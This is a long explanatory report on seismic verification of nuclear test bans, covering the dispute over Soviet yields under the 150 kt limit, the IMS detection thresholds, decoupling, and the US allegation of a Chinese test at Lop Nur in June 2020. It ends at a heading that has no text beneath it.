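The most useful reply, *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (Sykes and Cifuentes, 1984), used Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 and did not depend on the disputed bias. Sykes and Cifuentes selected explosions in eastern Kazakhstan that had released little natural stress from the surrounding rock, and calculated their yields from surface waves, which the hot mantle barely affects. They used these yields to calibrate a local scale for converting the P-wave magnitudes of other tests at the site into yields. The seven largest Soviet explosions turned out to have nearly identical yields, close to 150 kt.

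Such similar yields suggest that Soviet designers were working up to a ceiling, but do not by themselves show whether it was 150 kt or somewhat higher. Surface waves have also proved less reliable for estimating yield than seismologists believed in 1984.

In 1987 Evernden and Marsh applied a bias of 0.45 and still found a group of large tests above the limit, with yields from 155 to 195 kt and an average of about 175 kt. They suspected that the apparent excess came from a slightly larger bias, the properties of the local rock or a small error in the yield formula. They also thought the Soviet Union would gain no technical advantage by testing at 175 kt instead of 150 kt. Their estimates are consistent with small breaches, but are far below the 300 kt or more that critics alleged.

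Sykes offers a partial explanation for the spread between 0.35 and 0.45. He puts the bias at 0.3 to 0.4 for explosions in the same type of rock. But the United States conducted most of its tests in softer rock than the Soviet Union did at Shagan River, which weakened the American signals further and raised the overall difference to about 0.4 to 0.5.

Evernden and Marsh also compared the two countries' testing programs. In a thermonuclear weapon, a smaller nuclear device called the primary sets off the main stage, and designers need to test primaries often. In the first three years of US underground testing, many explosions had low yields. Without a correction for bias, the early Soviet program would have had no tests between 10 and 14 kt and a peak at 80 to 112 kt. Corrected for a bias above 0.35, it closely resembled the American program. This is supporting evidence at best, because it depends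 on both countries having designed and tested weapons in much the same way.

Five Soviet tests at Novaya Zemlya before 1976, with magnitudes of 6.4 to 6.5, allow a more specific check. The official correction of 0.2 would put their yields at 600 to 800 kt, which matched no known Soviet warhead. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya, 1964-1976* (Sykes and Wiggins, 1986) found a bias of about 0.35 for that site, which gives yields of 400 to 500 kt. The CIA had estimated from other evidence that the warheads on new Soviet missiles had yields of 300 to 600 kt. If these tests were of those warheads, the Soviet Union had finished testing them before the limit applied, which weakens the Heritage Foundation's argument about motive.

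Some government scientists agreed with the academic seismologists. The director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed US nuclear weapons and relied on testing, told Congress in 1985 that the laboratory had found no evidence of Soviet cheating. British government estimates were lower than American ones, and Ifft writes that US officials eventually accepted the British estimates as more accurate.

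By 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment had counted about 10 Soviet tests, out of more than 200 since 1974, whose best yield estimates might exceed 150 kilotons. The same methods put about as many US tests above the limit. Random error could explain both results, and the office judged them consistent with compliance.

### CORRTEX and the choice of method

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site with CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. CORRTEX uses a cable hung in a second hole, about ten meters from the one that holds the weapon. The shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments at the surface record how much of it remains at each moment. Analysts then fit these measurements to a formula from earlier US tests to obtain the yield.

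Administration officials claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kt. They based this figure on four trials in Nevada, and it held only for types of rock that US testers already knew. The officials quoted a factor of 2 for seismology, but the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a well-calibrated seismic network could be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

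According to van der Vink and Paine, an error of one meter in the distance between the weapon and the CORRTEX cable changes the yield estimate by about 50 kt for an explosion near 150 kt. The estimate also depends on which measurements analysts use. For Piledriver, a 62 kt US test in granite, measurements over 4.5 milliseconds gave yields from 45 to 175 kt, averaging 110 kt. Measurements over a narrower period of 3.7 milliseconds averaged 60 kt. Analysts needed experience of similar explosions in the same rock to choose that period, so CORRTEX also depends on calibration.

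The cable method did have one clear advantage for a government that distrusted Soviet data. An analyst could use it to estimate a yield without knowing anything about the mantle under Kazakhstan, so the disputed bias did not affect the estimate.

Broader policy also influenced which method each government favored. The Soviet Union wanted a complete test ban, under which seismic stations would still be useful but CORRTEX would not, because it cannot find a secret test. In 1988 a former US deputy assistant secretary of defense said that some American officials saw this limitation as an advantage because talks about CORRTEX would delay a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine, who quote this remark in their article, were critics of the administration's policy. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that helped set up seismic monitoring near Semipalatinsk,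 and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. Their article and the study are therefore not fully independent of each other.

The Soviet government rejected on-site cable measurements in the early 1980s but accepted them after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. A Soviet foreign ministry official explained that his government did not want to offend the United States while seeking agreements on strategic weapons and conventional forces in Europe.

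### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 each government let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions. Soviet scientists monitored a test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists monitored one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The two governments had agreed that both yields should be between 100 and 150 kt. They kept the official results secret, so the published figures come from newspapers and independent seismologists.

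| Explosion | Method | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | CORRTEX | 155–163 kt |
| Nevada | Soviet distant seismic stations | 140 kt |
| Semipalatinsk | American on-site measurement | 115 kt |
| Semipalatinsk | Soviet on-site measurement | 122 kt |
| Semipalatinsk | Lg waves at four stations within 750 km | 118 kt |
| Semipalatinsk | Surface waves | no more than 145 kt |

Van der Vink and Paine took the Nevada figures from *The Washington Post* and the Soviet news agency TASS. The on-site figures for Semipalatinsk appeared in *The New York Times*, and Sykes repeated them along with the surface-wave limit he and a colleague had calculated. Priestley, Walter and colleagues published the Lg estimate in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (1990). The team could use a Nevada relation between magnitude and yield because Lg waves bypass the mantle, and its estimate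 was within 4 percent of both on-site measurements.

The Nevada result was awkward for Washington because CORRTEX, the method it had promoted, measured an American test at 160 kt, above the limit. The State Department replied that the explosion had complied with the treaty, which may well be true. If CORRTEX is accurate to within a factor of 1.3, the true yield could have been from about 123 to 208 kt. But the administration was now making an allowance for measurement error in its own test that it had not made for Soviet tests.

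Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet side of the experiment, said in 2005 that the Nevada explosion had reached 180 kt. His claim is hard to reconcile with the 140 kt that TASS reported at the time.

### Ratification and the 1990 protocol

After the experiment, both governments were more confident that they could verify the treaty. In February 1990 the Bush administration softened the American charge, telling Congress only that "past evidence suggested" that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The two sides signed a new verification protocol on 1 June, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September.

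Besides on-site inspections and yield measurements, the protocol gave each side access to rock samples and details of how the other had placed the weapon underground. Each side had to announce all its tests. For specified tests, the monitoring side could also collect data at three seismic stations in the testing country. The US stations were in Oklahoma, South Dakota and Washington state, so they recorded Nevada tests from different directions.

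Soviet and later Russian monitors measured two US tests before American testing stopped in 1992. American monitors never got to measure a Soviet test under the new rules, because the last one took place on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force. The protocol therefore produced no measurements that could settle the earlier accusations.

### What the released Soviet yields showed

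*Characteristics of 96 underground nuclear explosions at the Semipalatinsk proving ground* (Bocharov, Zelentsov and Mikhailov, 1989) lists yields for a number of Soviet tests conducted between 1961 and 1972. These tests took place before the limit existed, so their yields cannot directly show whether the Soviet Union later complied. But they gave outside seismologists calibration data for the site where most of the suspected violations had occurred.

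Sykes first checked whether the published yields had been falsified. He derived a relation between magnitude and yield from other explosions around the world, correcting for how strongly the rock beneath each site absorbs seismic waves. The three largest published yields for Shagan River, 125, 140 and 165 kt, were close to what this relation predicted, even though he had not used them to derive it. Large falsifications would have stood out. Seismologists could thus at least test such data for consistency, although the Heritage Foundation had warned in 1984 that nobody could verify them.

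Sykes then estimated the yields of later tests, using P waves and, where available, Lg waves. His estimates for five explosions between 1976 and mid-1988 were above the limit, at 157, 158, 162, 169 and 170 kt. These exceed 150 kt by at most about 13 percent, which is within the uncertainty of his method, which he put at a factor of roughly 1.3 or slightly better. The only Shagan River test he could confidently place above 150 kt was a 193 kt explosion in July 1973, before the limit applied.

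Sykes concluded that all the tests under the treaty were consistent with compliance, but acknowledged that his estimates could not reliably reveal an excess of 10 percent or less. The tests most likely to have exceeded the limit were those of 18 August 1979 and 27 October 1984, which he estimated at 169 and 170 kt.

### What remains uncertain

Ifft later wrote that he still did not know whether the Soviet Union had ever exceeded 150 kt, by accident or on purpose, or how often the United States had done so. The evidence is strong enough to reject the charge of repeated tests at around 300 kt, but not to exclude a few smaller breaches. Even if Sykes's five highest estimates were exactly right, there would have been less than one breach every two years on average. The 1974 understanding tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

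The first estimates were so high for physical reasons, but researchers had demonstrated the bias by the early 1970s, so it does not explain why the accusations continued until 1990. The exact correction was hard to settle without calibration data, which were missing because successive administrations in Washington put off ratification for political reasons. Because the 1977 correction was too small, tests near the limit looked like violations.

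In 1988 the Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of five past tests and agreed that the figures could be published. The US government refused to release the figures, which were still classified at the end of 1991.

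## How small a nuclear test can be detected and identified?

The explosions in the dispute over the 150 kt limit were large enough to register around the world. Under the total ban of 1996, the smallest tests are the hardest cases. Showing that a nuclear explosion caused a weak signal usually requires a second kind of evidence.

### The International Monitoring System

The 1996 treaty provides for an International Monitoring System (IMS) of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), an assessment by a committee of American scientists, describes the four kinds of station.

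| Network | Planned stations | What it records | Can it show that an explosion was nuclear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Waves in the ground | No |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans | No |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound waves in the air, too low to hear | No |
| Radionuclide | 80, of which 40 also measure xenon gas | Radioactive particles and gases | Yes |

The seismic stations are the main means of detecting underground tests. Primary stations send data to Vienna continuously, and analysts request data from auxiliary stations after the primary network detects an event. Many primary stations are arrays, which are groups of seismometers whose combined recordings suppress noise and show the direction a wave came from. In 1989 NORSAR estimated that one seismometer in Norway could detect a Semipalatinsk explosion as small as about 0.5 kt. Combining the sensors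 of a nearby array raised the signal-to-noise ratio about fivefold, which lowered the threshold to 0.1 kt or less.

Six of the hydroacoustic stations use underwater microphones. The other five are seismometers on islands, where sound from the ocean turns into ground motion at the shore. A deep layer of the ocean carries sound so well that the network can detect explosions smaller than 1 ton in most of the open sea, but it cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one.

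Infrasound stations mainly monitor the atmosphere. With 42 of the 60 in operation, they could detect a 1 kt explosion in the air over about 80 percent of the Earth's surface.

Only the radionuclide stations can show that an explosion was nuclear. A nuclear explosion produces radioactive isotopes in known proportions, which differ from those a reactor releases. After a 1 kt explosion in the atmosphere, the chance that at least one station collects radioactive particles within 14 days averages about 97 percent. Rock traps most particles from an underground test, but xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything, can escape through cracks. If a tenth of the xenon from a 1 kt underground test escapes promptly, the chance of detection is about 88 percent.

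The smallest test that xenon can identify depends on how much of the gas leaks out. The National Research Council judged that xenon might be detectable off site after at least half of underground tests near 1 kt or larger, even when experienced testers conduct them, so a monitor cannot count on detecting it. Xenon-133, one of the four xenon isotopes that the stations look for, also has a half-life of about five days, so only about 1/64 of it remains after a month. Reactors that make medical isotopes release xenon too, and a few times a year they cause readings in the network's most suspicious category.

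Under the treaty, each member state decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. The treaty organization in Vienna publishes bulletins of detected events and screens out those that clearly look like earthquakes. States can add their own evidence. The United States, for example, uses satellites to look for nuclear explosions in the air and in space, and aircraft to collect radioactive debris. The National Research Council rated American monitoring above the IMS, but noted that secrecy limits the use of American data in diplomacy.

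### From 1 kiloton to 500 tons

The network was designed to detect an unconcealed explosion of 1 kt, and its working stations exceeded that goal years ago. The table gives the National Research Council's estimates for the primary seismic stations in 2007, when 38 of the planned 50 were sending data. The estimates are for a 90 percent probability of detection, which means that at least three stations record the event, enough to locate it.

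| Area | Magnitude (mb) | Yield where rock transmits waves well | Yield where rock absorbs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 3.8 | 220 tons | 560 tons |
| Asia, Europe and North Africa | 3.4 | 90 tons | 220 tons |

North Korea, most of Russia and large parts of China have rock that transmits waves well. Iran and much of Turkey do not.

The committee's conversion from magnitude to tons is deliberately cautious. The usual magnitude-yield line has a slope of 0.75, partly because larger devices are usually buried deeper. The committee assumed that nobody would set off a very small test at the shallow depth this pattern implies, so it used a slope of 1. With the usual slope, magnitude 3.4 in good rock would correspond to only about 40 tons.

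Stations closer to the explosion can detect much smaller tests. The National Research Council put the threshold at about 20 tons for places of interest with seismic stations within 1,600 km, compared with about 200 tons for global monitoring. Instruments at a test site could lower it to about 5 tons, but the host country would have to agree to them.

Higher frequencies also help analysts detect small tests. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced a Norwegian recording of a Soviet test of about half a kiloton, conducted about a minute after a large earthquake. The earthquake's waves hid the explosion on the usual low-frequency trace, but it stood out after analysts filtered the same recording for high frequencies.

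Floyd, the head of the CTBTO in Vienna, has given a less ambitious figure. On 6 February, he said that the IMS could detect nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more and had detected all six North Korean tests (CTBTO, 2026). In another CTBTO statement on 17 February, he used the same figure for "identifying events consistent with nuclear test explosions," which is harder than detecting them. A week later, in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, Floyd (2026) again described the figure as a detection limit, but added that the system registers extremely small events whose origin it cannot always determine.

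The figure is close to the 560 tons in the table, which applies to rock that absorbs seismic waves, anywhere in the world. It is therefore best understood as a level the network can reliably meet everywhere. In much of Asia, a well-coupled explosion of 200 tons (one in close contact with the rock) would very probably be detected, but governments might not agree on what it was.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

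About 21 seismic events a day worldwide exceed magnitude 4, and the number grows about tenfold for each unit the cutoff is lowered. Roughly 80 events a day exceed the 3.4 threshold, and almost all of them are natural.

Analysts can rule out most seismic events as nuclear tests from their location and depth. The Office of Technology Assessment found that more than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep to be explosions or in implausible places for a test. An event clearly deeper than 10 km is very unlikely to be an explosion, because nobody places a bomb that deep.

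Seismologists identify the remaining events by comparing different waves from each one. A shallow earthquake produces stronger surface waves than an explosion with the same body-wave magnitude. This comparison works at great distances, but the surface waves from a small explosion may be too weak for a distant station to measure, even when it detects the body waves. This is the main reason that distant stations can detect smaller explosions than they can identify.

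With closer stations, analysts can compare P waves with S waves. An explosion pushes the rock outward in all directions, which mainly generates P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and this shearing generates strong S waves, which shake the ground at right angles to their direction of travel. S waves travel at about 60 percent of the speed of P waves, so they arrive later and analysts can measure the two separately.

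The analyst filters the recording for high frequencies and divides the strength of the P wave by that of the S wave. A larger event strengthens both waves, so the ratio depends much less on size than either measurement does. A high ratio suggests an explosion. According to the National Research Council, the method has identified explosions as small as a few tons.

Where the rock absorbs S waves more than P waves, the ratio may make an earthquake look like an explosion. This is a problem in parts of the Middle East. Analysts can correct for it by measuring how known earthquakes in the region appear at the same station. Regions with many earthquakes provide plenty of data for this.

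The identification threshold is usually higher than the detection threshold, but the National Research Council expected that tests could be identified at or below the detection threshold in regions where S waves travel well. Detection in the table above requires three stations, while one or two nearby stations may be enough to compare P and S waves. The Council wanted more work on regions where S waves fade quickly.

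Even a perfect comparison of P and S waves would not show that an explosion was nuclear. Chemical explosives also push outward, and mines use several million tons of them every year. Large mine blasts usually set off many charges about 0.2 seconds apart, which can leave a recognizable pattern in the recording. But some lawful blasts lack this pattern, so its absence does not show that an explosion was nuclear.

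Confirming a low-yield test would probably require radioactive debris or an on-site inspection. Inspectors would look for radioactive xenon and argon-37, which forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike calcium in the surrounding ground. Argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days, so it lasts longer than most of the xenon. The treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometers, so the seismic location must be accurate enough for that area to include the site of the explosion.

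### How decoupling weakens the signal

In an ordinary underground test, the device sits close to the rock, and the shock wave crushes and cracks the surrounding rock. Decoupling means setting off the device in a large cavity. The energy then spreads over a much larger area of wall, so the pressure on the wall is lower. If the pressure stays below the rock's elastic limit, the wall springs back without breaking, and much less energy enters the ground as seismic waves.

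Seismologists call such an explosion "fully decoupled," although it still produces a signal, as the National Research Council pointed out. Making the cavity larger would not reduce the signal further.

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that decoupling reduces the seismic signal by up to a factor of 70 at low frequencies, but only by about 7 to 10 at high frequencies. A factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by about 1.85 units. A decoupled one-kiloton explosion would then look like a well-coupled explosion of about 14 tons, or 100 to 140 tons using the high-frequency factors.

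The main evidence for full decoupling is Sterling, a small nuclear explosion that the United States set off in 1966 in a salt cavity left by an earlier test. The National Research Council used data from Sterling to calculate the effect for a 1 kt explosion. One small test in salt is limited evidence about larger explosions or other kinds of rock, so the factor of 70 is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

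The size of decoupled test that a monitor can detect depends heavily on the seismic frequency it uses. In favorable rock in Asia, the IMS has a 90 percent chance of detecting a well-coupled explosion of about 90 tons. The equivalent threshold for a decoupled test is about 6 kt if decoupling reduces the signal by a factor of 70, but only 0.6 to 0.9 kt if the factor is 7 to 10. The National Academies, the council's parent body, concluded that a tester in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below 1 kt, even with full decoupling, to keep the chance of detection by the IMS at 10 percent or less.

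That conclusion allows for regional monitoring, which can use higher frequencies. It also assumes that a cautious government would want a better than even chance of escaping detection. But it concerns only detection. A fully decoupled 1 kt explosion in good rock would have a magnitude of about 2.6 if the factor of 70 applied. Around 500 natural events of that size occur worldwide each day, and a monitor would still have to distinguish the explosion from them.

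A cavity does not hide other evidence of a test and may make some of it stronger. Radioactive gas is more likely to escape from a decoupled test because the explosion does not shock-heat the rock as intensely as an ordinary test does. Satellite images, intercepted communications or people who took part may also reveal the digging of the cavity. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) stressed that an evader must suppress all the signals, since any one of them could lead to discovery.

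### Does decoupling defeat the ban?

The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* records that the US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty in October 1999. Many opponents doubted that anyone could verify it. Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, renewed the criticism in February 2026. He accused China of using decoupling and argued that, because very small tests escape detection, "the treaty becomes basically a fig leaf." The Russian state news agency TASS quoted him in *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests*.

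American technical reviews have been less pessimistic. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment ruled out decoupling above 10 kt, because nobody could secretly build a large and strong enough cavity and the muffled signal might still reveal the test. It thought decoupling was possible at a few kilotons, but that it would be difficult and expensive, and that the evader could not be sure the test would stay secret. The 2002 review similarly found a significant chance that the IMS would detect a decoupled test at all but very low yields.

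These positions partly overlap. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that a state might conduct a few small tests without anyone identifying them as nuclear. Yeaw's argument also depends on the claim that such tests matter enough to make the ban worthless. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, offered a useful standard for judging that claim in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He quoted the strategist Fred Iklé, who wrote in 1961 that what counts is the political and military consequences of a violation.

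By that standard, the treaty remains largely effective if militarily important tests require yields that monitors can detect. Designing a new high-yield weapon without detectable tests would be risky for a country with little experience. A country with a long record of testing can learn more from a small explosion because it can compare the result with old data. The fig-leaf argument therefore applies more to the established nuclear powers than to newcomers.

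If the American accusation against China is correct, a state did use decoupling, but it failed to keep the test secret from US intelligence. It may still have left the United States without evidence that convinces others. The argument that decoupling is expensive and risky also has a weakness. It rests on engineering judgment, because nobody can count the evasions that monitors missed.

### The Nevada experiment of September 2026

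On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off chemical explosives in P Tunnel, in Area 12 of its Nevada test site. The agency said the experiment was mainly intended to improve the detection of decoupled explosions, and linked it directly to the test that Washington alleges China conducted in June 2020 (NNSA, 2026). China had called that allegation "entirely unfounded" (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment*, 2026).

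The instruments covered most of the signals an underground explosion might produce. Accelerometers and seismometers measured ground shaking, and infrasound sensors measured low-frequency sound in the air. Others recorded electromagnetic signals and the weather. The researchers had added radioactive tracers to the explosion, and they used samplers to check for these and for chemical traces. Such tracers can show how gas moves through the rock toward the surface, which matters because escaping gas may be the only proof that a muffled explosion was nuclear.

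NNSA plans to use the data to check its models of underground explosions and to refine the algorithms that detect them. Because the researchers know the size of the chemical explosion, they can compare predictions with recordings, but the results may not hold in different rock. A chemical charge also lacks a nuclear device's burst of neutrons and gamma rays, so it cannot reproduce every signature.

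The announcement gave neither the size of the charge nor any results. It shows that the US government thinks detection of decoupled tests is worth improving, but it provides no new threshold and no new evidence about China.

### Tests close to zero yield

Some nuclear experiments release so little energy that even a dense seismic network would not detect them. A release equal to 1 kg of TNT is 500,000 times smaller than Floyd's 500 tons, and 5,000 times smaller than the 5 tons that instruments at a test site might detect.

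At this scale, governments also dispute what the treaty prohibits, because it does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States interprets it as a "zero-yield" ban, which forbids any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The United States considers subcritical experiments lawful because each generation of splitting atoms is smaller than the last, so the reaction dies out. It considers supercritical experiments, in which each generation is larger, forbidden. A looser reading would allow supercritical experiments that release negligible nuclear energy compared with the chemical explosives that set them off.

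American officials have suspected Russia of acting on the looser reading. DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, that US compliance reports had found that Russia conducted supercritical tests despite its moratorium. He gave no dates, places, yields or evidence. Russia had already denied a similar accusation in 2019, and according to TASS, the treaty organization then confirmed that Russia was complying. The IMS could not have established compliance for very small tests, because a lack of detections is consistent with both compliance and a series of experiments far below its threshold.

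Floyd described the range below 500 tons as extending "all the way down to zero plus," and said the treaty's negotiators had foreseen the difficulty. The negotiators provided for consultations, confidence-building measures and on-site inspections to address disputes that sensor data could not settle. States could adopt some of these measures voluntarily before the treaty enters into force, and more spending could improve the IMS. But additional distant stations would lower the detection threshold without bringing it to zero. Checking for supercritical experiments would require access to the sites where they take place, and probably measurements during the experiments.

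The disagreement already affects policy. In autumn 2025 President Donald Trump told the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno said in February 2026 that the president was referring to Russian and Chinese tests. The US government therefore now justifies a possible return to testing partly by citing tests that no remote system can confirm or rule out.

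## What can be established about the alleged Chinese test of June 2020?

The United States accuses China of secretly exploding a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 at its Lop Nur test site in Xinjiang. The public evidence is a seismic signal far weaker than an explosion of about 500 tons would produce, which is the smallest nuclear test the IMS can reliably identify.

### The accusation and the denial

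DiNanno made the accusation in Geneva on 6 February 2026. He said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, had used decoupling to hide them, and was preparing for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons." In 2019 the State Department had reported only that China "probably carried out" several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes the speech as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 treaty.

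Yeaw gave details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. He said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude of 2.75 at 9:18 UTC, from a source about 720 km away at Lop Nur. The station, at Makanchi in the east of the country, belongs to the IMS. According to Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, Yeaw said the data fitted neither an earthquake nor mining blasts. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion." He called the event a nuclear test that had set off a runaway chain reaction, but would not say how large it was.

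Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian had already called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February. He said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

### What the recordings show

On 6 February the CTBTO said that the IMS had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this finding. On 17 February it reported that the IMS had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC on the day of the alleged test. The CTBTO could not confidently assess their cause from its own data. The two statements are compatible, because a network can detect an event without identifying it.

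The two events are not in the organization's reviewed bulletin, which lists the events its analysts have checked. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) found only one entry for the region around Lop Nur that day, a magnitude 3.87 event at 10:38 UTC, which he considered too strong to be the alleged test. It is apparently the same event that the US Geological Survey recorded at magnitude 4.1, about 200 km from the test site.

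Kitov then searched three days of IMS data for weaker events. His program compared the recordings with those of 76 known events in the region and flagged signals with nearly the same shape. This method can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. It found 30 candidates, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred at hours and in places that suggested mining or other industry. No analyst had yet reviewed the candidates, and Kitov did not single out any as a possible test.

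At these distances, his method works only if the new event is within several kilometers of a known one. The catalog he used covers 2003 to 2025, so it contains no declared Chinese test for comparison. The search shows that the bulletin misses many small events near Lop Nur, but the search cannot confirm or rule out a nuclear test.

Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) explains that two closely spaced jolts, such as those at 9:18, can come from an underground explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, but also from earthquakes. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from a foreign policy institute in Berlin, favors an explosion and a collapse. But a cavity collapses where the explosion took place, and the coordinates the CTBTO published for the two events are about 59 km apart, so this explanation requires location errors of tens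 of kilometers. Errors that large are plausible for such weak signals, but they would also make it less certain that the signals came from the test site. A collapse also fits poorly with full decoupling, in which the cavity wall should spring back without breaking.

NORSAR, the Norwegian observatory, examined the signal independently. It found strong P waves compared with S waves, as an explosion would produce. But it warned that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern when the evidence comes from only one good station. Earthquakes send out S waves unevenly, and a single station may lie in a direction where they are weak. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation, and it could not locate the event precisely.

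A stronger event provides more data for comparison with past earthquakes and nuclear tests. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) makes this comparison for a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site, whose waves were about 100 times larger than those of a magnitude 2.75 event. Recordings of the event at stations across central Asia resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests.

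### What yields the signal permits

If the signal did come from an explosion, the Semipalatinsk line is a reasonable starting point for estimating the yield, because the rock under large parts of China also transmits seismic waves well. For a magnitude of 2.75, the line gives 10^((2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75) kt, or about 5 tons. This assumes that the explosive was in close contact with the rock. If a cavity had reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70, the true yield would have been about 380 tons.

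The factor of 70 comes from a test in salt. The National Research Council expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock, and according to Liang, China's past tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the area suited to decoupling because the site is in a salt lake. But salt at the surface does not establish that there is a thick layer at the depth of a test. The reduction also depends on the shape of the cavity. Kitov cites experiments with chemical explosives in which long, tunnel-like cavities reduced the signal by a factor of only about 5 to 10.

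The table shows how the yield depends on the decoupling factor and on the slope of the magnitude-yield line. The second row uses the slope of 1 that the National Research Council preferred for very small tests.

| Line | Close contact with rock | Factor of 20 | Factor of 40 | Factor of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk, slope 0.75 | 5 tons | 110 tons | 220 tons | 380 tons |
| Same magnitude at 1 kt, slope 1 | 20 tons | 400 tons | 800 tons | 1,400 tons |

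Published estimates fall within the same range. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told NPR that the signal would correspond to a yield of perhaps tens of tons, or hundreds of tons or even a kiloton if the explosion took place in a large cavity. SWP attributes an estimate of 10 tons to the State Department and multiplies it by 20 to 40, which gives 200 to 400 tons.

We can have little confidence in any of these figures. Jih and colleagues fitted their Semipalatinsk line to explosions of at least 2 kt, nearly 400 times larger than 5 tons. The ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 were also too large to check the line at such small yields. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives them magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. UC San Diego's *China earthquakes and nuclear tests* puts the last of them, in July 1996, at magnitude 4.9 and about 1 to 5 kt. The Semipalatinsk line gives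 4 kt for that test, which is within this range, but the test's seismic waves were about 140 times larger than those recorded in 2020.

The extrapolation is so long that the choice of slope alone changes the estimated yield by a factor of almost four. A magnitude from one station can easily be wrong by 0.3 units, which changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5. The calculation also assumes that 2.75 is a body-wave magnitude, but SWP calls it a reading on the Richter scale, which seismologists devised for nearby earthquakes.

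The decoupling factor of 70 can also be applied in more than one way. The table multiplies the apparent yield by 70, which gives 380 tons using the Semipalatinsk line. An analyst could instead treat 70 as the reduction in the size of the seismic waves and add 1.85, the logarithm of 70, to the magnitude before using the same line, which gives about 1.6 kt. The two methods agree only if the line's slope is 1.

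SWP nevertheless uses its estimate of 200 to 400 tons as evidence that the explosion was nuclear, arguing that lawful weapons experiments with chemical explosives release less. This reasoning is circular, because the estimate is that high only if China muffled the explosion in a cavity, and the recordings do not show that it did. Without a cavity, a modest chemical explosion could have caused the shaking. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, told Science that "only a few to several tons" could have been enough.

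### What depends on undisclosed intelligence

The seismic data do not establish that the event was nuclear, that it took place in a cavity or that China is preparing larger tests. These claims depend on other information that the US government may hold. When NPR asked Yeaw whether there was any such information, he declined to answer.

The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) says that outsiders who haven't seen the intelligence reports cannot rule out that analysts mistook a large conventional blast or a permitted subcritical experiment for a nuclear test. PISM still infers that the United States had high confidence in its assessment, because no member of Congress with access to the intelligence has disputed the Biden administration's findings. Their silence is weak evidence, since legislators who see secret assessments are not free to discuss them.

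China's reaction is also ambiguous. SWP thinks the accusation is more credible because Beijing has offered no convincing alternative explanation. It adds that China and Russia both declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the US test site in Nevada. But a government may also want to keep lawful experiments secret.

China has a motive to test because it has conducted only 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, and is expanding its arsenal. Satellite images show new tunnels and drilling at Lop Nur. Renny Babiarz, an imagery analyst, told Science that two recent shafts were "most likely" for tests with a nuclear yield. The images support DiNanno's claim about preparations more than his claim about 2020, and they cannot show what yields China plans.

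Even a reliable yield estimate would not show what a test was for. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, sees both benign and less benign reasons to plan a test of hundreds of tons, according to Michigan Public (2026). One benign reason would be to check that a warhead cannot explode by accident. SWP considers 200 to 400 tons unusually high for a safety test, but Rodgers and Bermudez cite an American safety test in 1957, Coulomb-C, that unexpectedly yielded 500 tons. The difference between 5 tons and several hundred matters militarily, because tests between 100 tons and 1 kt could help a state improve its weapon designs, according to the National Research Council, which Liang cites.

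### What evidence could settle the question

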